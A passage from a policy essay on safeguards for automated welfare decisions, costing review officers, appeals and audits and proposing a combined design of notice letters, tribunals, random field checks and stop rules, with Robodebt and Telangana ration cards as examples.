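Approval by elected politicians would be a weaker safeguard. Robodebt was a cabinet's own savings measure, and people on benefits rarely have much public support. But a public report would have had to state that the scheme averaged annual income, and anyone who had claimed benefits for half a year could have seen the error.

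### Cost, delay and favouritism

Finance ministries will object to the cost. Suppose an officer costs R500,000 a year, including an office and equipment. The 143 officers who review every refusal would cost about R72 million, or 2.7% of what the example programme pays out. The 57 who hear appeals would cost R29 million, and the seven who do field checks R3.5 million. If the reviewers corrected 24,000 wrongful refusals, the largest expense would be the R107 million a year that the programme already owed those applicants.

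Skipping a check doesn't always reduce an agency's work. HMRC dropped its payroll check because it lacked staff, and then handled over 22,500 calls about the scheme. Dropping the check also moved costs onto families. Around 13,700 families lost payments by mistake, but by April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, about £63 each. If an agency doesn't count claimants' losses, careful checks will look too expensive.

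Delay is a fair objection to reviewing every refusal. The 143 officers would need a year to review 400,000 cases. If the cases all arrived in January, the average applicant would wait about six months. Deciding 40,000 appeals within two months of a single deadline would take about 343 officers rather than 57. Agencies can avoid much of this by spreading renewals over the year. They can also let the software approve people immediately and keep paying existing recipients until an official decides, so that a queue harms fewer people.

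The objection about favouritism is harder to answer. Besides the research on bail in Kentucky, Green cites other studies that found racial bias in how American judges used risk scores. A welfare official could also favour some families for bad reasons, and the risk is greatest when she has to judge need instead of checking a fact.

A reserve limits how much harm favouritism can do. Suppose the example programme keeps 3,000 places for families whom the formula describes badly, and officials give a third of them to friends. That would be a scandal, but it would affect only 1,000 places, while automated checks wrongly refuse 60,000 people. The programme could reduce the risk by having two people from different offices decide each case and by publishing how many places each office gives out. Random field checks would also help, because they bring in families who have no connections and didn't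 know they could ask.

### One combined design

No single design catches all the faults, but an agency could combine them:

1. Before launch, the agency publishes the rule, the legal advice and the evidence that its staff can correct mistakes. A named official signs the decision.
2. Before refusing or stopping a benefit, the agency tells the person which record or rule is responsible and gives her a month to answer. Existing recipients keep their payments during that month.
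3. An official decides disputed cases and can disregard a record, accept new evidence or use a reserve place.
4. The claimant can appeal to an independent tribunal. If the tribunal finds a rule unlawful, the agency must appeal promptly or apply the ruling to everyone.
5. An outside auditor field-checks 2,000 random refusals a year and publishes the error rate for each reason.
6. If a rate passes its limit, the agency halts that check and reopens every case it affected.

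If a fifth of the 400,000 people facing refusal replied to the letter, and each reply took an officer 30 minutes, the agency would need about 29 officers to handle the replies. It would also need 57 for appeals and seven for field checks, making 93 in total, about two-thirds of the number needed to review every refusal. The agency might need fewer, because some replies would prevent an appeal. Batch corrections would take extra staff when they happened.

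A letter sent before Telangana cancelled Bismillah Bee's ration card would have let her dispute the false record that her husband owned a car. An official could then have separated his record from Syed Hyder Ali's while she kept collecting her rice.

The design would work less well if she never got the letter or couldn't read it. A sample of 2,000 would include only one refusal in 200, so hers probably wouldn't be in it. The agency should therefore visit or phone before it stops a food benefit because someone hasn't replied. If the field checks found many false matches, a batch correction might still restore her card.

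Suppose Rosa still has the van but it has no engine, so her score doesn't fit her circumstances. Her reply to the letter would lead to a visit, and the official could give her a reserve place if the family was as poor as she said. No other family would lose its place.

This is the least certain of the three results. The reserve might be empty, or the official might misjudge her. Other families with broken vans might never reply, and the auditor would meet only a few of them. The auditor should therefore judge sampled families by how they live as well as by the formula, and report scores that are correctly calculated but misleading. If the auditor often found broken vehicles, the ministry could stop counting them, as the refugee programme in Turkey stopped counting women as working adults.

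Liam received a false debt because Robodebt used an unlawful rule that averaged his income over the year. Publishing the legal advice might have stopped the scheme before it began. If the government had gone ahead anyway, the auditor would have compared a sample of debts with people's payslips. The stop rule would have to cover debts as well as refusals, but an error rate like Robodebt's would have exceeded any reasonable limit. The first tribunal ruling against averaging would have forced the department either to defend the method in public or to drop it for everyone. Because the department would have tagged every debt that relied on averaging, it could have cancelled Liam's without waiting for him to complain.

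A determined government could still get around this. It might publish misleading advice, as officials misled their colleagues over Robodebt, although the auditor's figures would be harder to dismiss. It could also ask parliament to make averaging lawful. The tribunal would then have to apply the new law, and Liam would owe the money unless a court found that law unconstitutional.
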